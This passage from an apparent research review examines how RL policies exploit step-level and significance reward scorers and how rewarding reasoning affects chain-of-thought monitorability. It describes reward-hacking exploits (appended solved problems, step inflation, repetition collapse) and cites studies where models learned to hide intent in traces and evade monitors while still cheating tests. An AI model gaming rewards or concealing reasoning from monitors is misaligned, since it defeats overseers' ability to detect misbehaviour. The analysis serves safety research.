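The most common defence is a gate, which gives step rewards only if the final answer is correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that needed one. Its reward summed a correctness score and terms for using retrieved text and avoiding wasteful searches. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

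Verma's gated reward is

R = F + F · σ(F) · (other terms)

where F is the word overlap between the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The other terms count for nothing when F is 0 and for 73% of their value when F is 1. The gated version did better, although a comparison run without the gate survived with lower performance. This is evidence from one author's runs with one agent.

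When every attempt fails, a gate gives all the outputs zero reward, however much their reasoning differs, so training cannot reinforce the good segments in failed traces. Verma recommends always applying rewards and penalties for format, safety and repetition, rewarding progress that a program can verify, and using a softer gate early in training. But any gate that gives wrong answers some reward also restores some of the policy's incentive to collect reward without solving the problem.

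A gate also lets flawed reasoning through when a policy can guess the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. Among state-of-the-art models, 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. This mismatch was very rare on competition mathematics, where a guess is unlikely to be right, so the problem should matter mainly for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The paper's own reward uses a gate, but it adds a bonus only if the critique also agrees with a human one.

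Even when the policy properly works out a correct answer, some of its steps can exploit the scorer. The trace with the slip passes the gate and still receives 1.05. Cheng and colleagues report a more damaging case, from a run with a checker and doubled process rewards. At training step 361, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive outputs that the checker accepted, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Treating such outputs as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

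#### Differences and caps

Penalizing drops in the score removes the reward for detours, but the policy can still gain by inflating the final score. The 100 tokens that raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 would by themselves add 0.62 to the reward, unless a final term returns the potential to zero, as in potential-based shaping.

Caps are cruder. If no segment can earn more than 0.30, the correction in s4 earns 0.30 as one segment but 0.60 if the policy splits it into two, so the cap rewards splitting. Capping the total at 0.75 removes the advantage of the trace with the slip. But a trace whose value rises from 0.20 to 0.60, falls to 0.30 and returns to 0.60 would still earn 0.70, nearly the maximum, without getting past the discovery of the cycle.

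#### Rules about format and length

Format rules are easy to apply and worked well against appended problems, but someone has to discover each exploit before a rule can exclude it. For example, a rule that requires a boxed answer would exclude "Thank you", but not a sentence of empty reasoning followed by a boxed guess.

Length limits restrain padding and step inflation, but they increase the incentive to produce very short outputs. Letting a program place the cuts is probably safer than relying on the policy's own tags, because the policy then cannot change the number of steps just by moving a tag. It may still be able to influence the cuts through its writing. SWAP, for example, extends each segment to the next line break, so a policy could produce fewer segments by writing longer paragraphs. It is unknown whether training would ever lead a policy to do this.

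#### A small weight on the process term

Giving step scores a small weight doesn't necessarily prevent a policy from exploiting them. In *ScalePRM*, weights of 40% and 20% were enough to produce step inflation and the collapse to one step.

GRPO's normalization helps explain why. Suppose that all four outputs in a group are correct and that 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of their steps are marked as correct. Only the step term distinguishes the outputs, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether that term's weight is 0.4 or 0.01. A small weight therefore offers little protection on problems that the policy always solves or always fails, unless the developer normalizes the outcome and step terms separately, as SWAP does.

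#### Several scorers

Another defence is to combine scorers with different weaknesses, for instance by using the lower of their scores. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this because their policies exploited the Skywork and Qwen models in very different ways. An empty promise to solve the problem passes a check for errors, but a model that estimates the chance of success should give it a low score.

They did not test the combination. Scorers can also share weaknesses, as those in the ensemble in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* did, and the policy could still learn to produce text that every scorer overrates.

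### Which attacks carry over to significance scores

Most of these experiments used models that scored correctness rather than significance. The Skywork models come closest to scoring significance, because differences between their successive scores would estimate changes in continuation value. None of these studies used such differences to train a policy, so the table's entries are inferred from how the scores work.

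| Attack | Sampled continuation values | Answer log-probability gain | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a solved problem | Should fail, because a checker marks the answer to the original problem | Should fail, because the reference answer belongs to the original problem | Likely to work on some |
| Err and recover | Works only while recovery is uncertain | Works if falls cost nothing | Works if falls cost nothing |
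| Split one step into several | No gain if the rewards are differences | No gain if the rewards are differences | Works if the reward is a share or a fixed amount per step |
| Use persuasive wording | Should fail unless it helps the policy | May work | Likely to work |
| Write almost nothing | Earns almost nothing | Earns almost nothing | Depends on whether the scorer requires progress |

The table assumes that high scores earn a reward. If the only effect of the scores is a penalty for low ones, the policy can avoid it under any scorer by writing almost nothing. Only the outcome reward then encourages the policy to do the necessary reasoning.

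Scoring segments by their gain in answer log-probability may allow an exploit that a judge of correctness would not. A policy could state a guessed answer in its first segment and then derive it. If the guess is right, the first segment gets most of the gain, and the derivation that follows looks redundant. A length penalty based on these scores would then penalize the actual reasoning.

Scores that measure how strongly the policy's own answer depends on a segment have a different weakness. They don't use the reference answer, so a segment can score highly even when the policy's answer is wrong. *ScalePRM* reports a related failure with a reward for the policy's confidence in its own output. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy collapsed after 150 steps as the policy became confident in wrong answers. The masking and gradient methods described earlier are probably less vulnerable to this,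 because they only weight an advantage that still depends on the reference answer.

A developer could test these inferences by repeating the last experiment in *Reward Under Attack* with a significance score as the only reward, and tracking accuracy with a checker not used in training. This would be a poor way to train a model, but it would show which exploits the score permits when there are no other rewards to hide them.

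## What scoring the reasoning does to its value as evidence

Developers also read traces to find out why a model acted as it did. They often use a monitor, a second model that reads the trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. Safety researchers call the trace the chain of thought, and they call its usefulness for this purpose monitorability. A significance scorer changes the text the policy writes, so it may also change what a monitor can find in it.

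*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning traces are informative. On hard tasks, a model has to write down intermediate results because it can't do enough steps of reasoning internally. On easier tasks, it may tend to think out loud even when it doesn't need to. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model loses no reward by stating a bad intention in its trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the trace itself, for example for being short or using valid steps, could make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

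Significance scores protect the text that the answer needs but not the rest, including remarks that a monitor could use.

### Three degrees of pressure

A judge that rewards how a segment reads puts the most direct pressure on the reasoning. The policy can raise its reward by changing the wording without changing the decision, so training might remove stated doubts, admissions of guessing and mentions of motives that look bad.

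A penalty on segments that add little to the answer could train the policy to leave out rejected options, caveats and mentions of outside influences, because the policy can often reach the same answer without them. This could happen even though the penalty doesn't depend on how the segments read.

Of the three, a score computed only from the answer's probability and used as a reward with no length penalty puts the least pressure on the reasoning. It doesn't reward reasons that leave the probability unchanged, but it doesn't necessarily penalize them.

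An invented example shows the difference. A multiple-choice medical question mentions that most doctors choose D, which is also the reference answer. The table uses the penalty formula from SWAP (Li and colleagues) with τ = 1. For a one-token answer, each segment's share is then proportional to the answer's probability before the segment divided by its probability after it.

| Segment | Probability of D afterwards | Plain gain | Share of penalty |
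|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | | |
| "The question says most doctors choose D." | 0.50 | 0 | 0.28 |
| "I'm not sure the blood test fits D." | 0.40 | −0.22 | 0.35 |
| "B would explain the fever but not the rash." | 0.50 | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| "The rash and its timing point to D." | 0.95 | +0.64 | 0.15 |

The first two sentences get 63% of the penalty, although they are the ones that would alert a monitor that the answer may rest on what other doctors think. If the best-so-far gain is used only as a reward, the last sentence gets 0.64 and the others get zero. Even then, subtracting the group's mean, as SWAP does, can turn a zero into a small penalty.

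The outcome reward discourages the policy from dropping doubts that help it answer correctly. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned five models on 800 of their own correct traces, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell for all five, from 50.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. But the outcome reward doesn't discourage the policy from dropping a doubt that has no effect on the answer, or an admission that the prompt influenced the answer.

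### Rewarding how the trace reads

The best-known evidence on direct pressure comes from OpenAI, where Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized models for signs of reward hacking in their traces. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the models learned to hide their intent and continued to reward hack.

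In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure by training a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. In the version they selected for further study, 86.3% of solutions exploited the visible tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these.

A judge of significance does not look for misbehaviour, so its effect may be milder. But it could make traces misleading in another way, by rewarding steps that only look important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared judges' ratings with changes in continuation value, estimated from 50 completions at each step. Two self-checks in one geometry trace read almost alike, but one had no effect and the other found a sign error, raising the chance of the final answer from about 52% to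 94%. Judges were generally much less accurate than the sampling noise allowed. A judge trained for the task did much better on incorrect responses but remained poor on correct ones.

### Length penalties

Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide the broadest test of length penalties. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three methods. The first cut off outputs at a fixed limit, the second put a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct outputs for being shorter than others in their group. They tested the second method at three target lengths, for a total of 15 settings.

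Their measure of faithfulness is how much a trace helps other models predict the policy's answers to related questions:

faithfulness = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If a trace raises the predictors' accuracy from 60% to 72%, it scores 30%, because it adds 12 of the 40 points needed to reach perfect accuracy. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, target lengths shortened traces by about 70% and lowered faithfulness from 38.4% to around 21%. But for Qwen3-8B, the group-relative penalty shortened traces by 65% and raised faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1%.

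Most of the loss came from less consistent answers, not from missing text. For example, the original Olmo3 model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its traces gave that as the reason. After training with a medium target length, glucose was still the main factor given in its traces, but its answers depended on glucose much less reliably. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

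Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell when a cue had changed a model's answer. Their score essentially multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor correctly identifies by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81. When the cue was a user's political views or other preferences, the monitor's score was never more than 0.08 lower for a trained model than for its original.

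Misleading remarks in medical questions gave a similar result except at the shortest target, 512 tokens, where the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Among Qwen3-8B responses that followed the cue, the monitor classified 40% as having traces that ignored it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B's traces more often mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming a clinical argument. The drops in score depended more on how much training had shortened the traces than on their final length.

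Anwar and colleagues found a steadier decline in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it with a length penalty on correct answers, and a language-model judge scored the traces from 0 to 4 for readability and for containing all the reasoning needed. The average score on difficult science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 steps and 3.480 after 200. It also fell on competition mathematics, from 3.869 to 3.628, and on general knowledge questions, from 3.958 to 3.872. These scores measure how complete and clear a trace looks, not whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

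In the same experiment, traces on the science questions shrank from an average of 71 sentences to 24. The share of consequential passages was 29.0% before and 26.4% after, with overlapping margins of error. That share should have risen if the penalty had mainly removed text that didn't affect the answer. The penalty seems to have removed consequential and inconsequential text in similar proportions, so it could have been better targeted.

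Better targeting might not preserve evidence, though. *OwlSight* (2026) removed redundant reasoning from traces while keeping the answers and the main logical steps. Its monitor's average score across 11 categories of behaviour fell from 69.6 to 65.5 on a fine-grained measure and from 66.8 to 60.8 on a coarser one, so text that was redundant for the answer had helped the monitor.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues report differing results from two other studies. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing length above a threshold reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

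### Rewards based on the answer

Even rewards for the answer alone change traces. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters using rewards for correct answers and format. They used a score similar to the one above to measure how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within 300 steps, but it then fell by 0.04 by step 800. Training on a mixture of subjects and instruction-following tasks raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09 over the same periods. The early gains use the best score in the first 300 steps, so random variation probably inflates them.

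In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results with a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. They measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed when they cut the trace short, and whether a second model could reach an answer from the trace without the question. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the other tasks, the model learned equally well without writing any reasoning.

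Adding both measures to the reward improved both measures without lowering accuracy. The first is similar to a significance score because it is calculated from the answer's probability when the trace is cut off at successive points, but it applies to the whole trace rather than to individual segments. A policy could also raise it without making the trace more informative, by delaying the sentence that settles the answer.

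Anwar and colleagues tested a reward computed entirely from output probabilities. For output oᵢ and its trace zᵢ, among n samples for the same prompt x, the reward is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average over the four traces is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be 0.

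Training the shortened GPT-OSS model with this reward and a constraint on how much its outputs could change for a given trace recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. In the programming experiment, the same approach reduced the share of exploitative solutions from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the rest.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which introduced the reward, explains why it might help. It aims to increase the mutual information between the trace Z and the output O, given the prompt X. If Y is a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, this information has two parts:

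I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

A monitor looking for cheating needs the first part, but training can raise the total by increasing only the second, for example by making the policy copy its program into the trace. The paper argues that monitorability can't get worse if training only adds information about the output to the trace, though it acknowledges that training may not work this way.

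These results do not carry over directly to the answer log-probability gain. The mutual-information reward uses the policy's own output, so it can credit a sentence that reveals why the policy is about to give a wrong answer. The gain uses the reference answer, so it would give the same sentence a negative score.

### Developers' policies

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. Under this policy, the language models whose scores feed into the reward should not see the chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which the company describes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026).

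OpenAI has not always followed the policy. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it disclosed that graders had seen traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability.

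Anthropic has had similar accidents. It reported exposing about 8% of traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek also kept learned judges out of R1-Zero's reward, though for a different reason.

A judge that scores segments of the trace would clearly conflict with OpenAI's policy. It is less clear whether the policy would rule out a length penalty or a score based on answer probability. Neither requires a grader to read the trace, but both make the reward depend on its contents.

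How easily a policy adapts to such a reward may depend on how well it can control its own trace. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time in long traces, and that reinforcement learning lowered this ability more than tenfold. Pachocki and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase it, so the low figures from early 2026 may not hold for later models.

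### The case for scoring reasoning

Shorter traces could be easier to audit. Removing two-thirds of the segments would cut the two-hour human audit described earlier to about 45 minutes. Automated monitors can also do worse with more text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a monitor missed 19% of violations when given only a log of actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. The cause is unknown. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications in the trace, rather than failed because the text was long.

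Scoring steps can also make reasoning easier to check. Korbak and colleagues say supervising the reasoning process could lead models to reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They accept that a large improvement in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize unsupported steps and preserve valid partial derivations. They report fewer hallucinations and more faithful steps, with accuracy maintained or improved. But a step can be well supported without being the reason for the model's answer, so this kind of faithfulness differs from the kind Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured.

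### What researchers have tested on significance scorers

The experiments that measured monitorability after training did not use segment significance scores. Only Du and colleagues tested such scorers directly, and they compared the scorers' accuracy.

| Claim | Closest evidence | Tested on significance scorers? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges often misidentify the steps that matter | Judges' ratings compared with sampled continuation values | Yes |
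| Rewarding how segments read can hide motives | Training against monitors that look for misbehaviour | No |
| Penalizing low-scoring segments removes doubts and mentions of influences | Penalties on total length, and edited traces | No |
| Rewards based on answer probability can keep traces informative | Rewards for whole traces | No |

Researchers could use SWAP to test the third claim, because Li and colleagues have already trained the same model with a weighted penalty and with an evenly split one. They could insert misleading cues into the prompts and compare how often a monitor detects the cues' influence in each model's traces. They would first have to match the traces for length, because the weighted penalty produced shorter ones, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that greater shortening was associated with lower monitorability. A third model, trained with shuffled scores, would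 provide the control suggested earlier.
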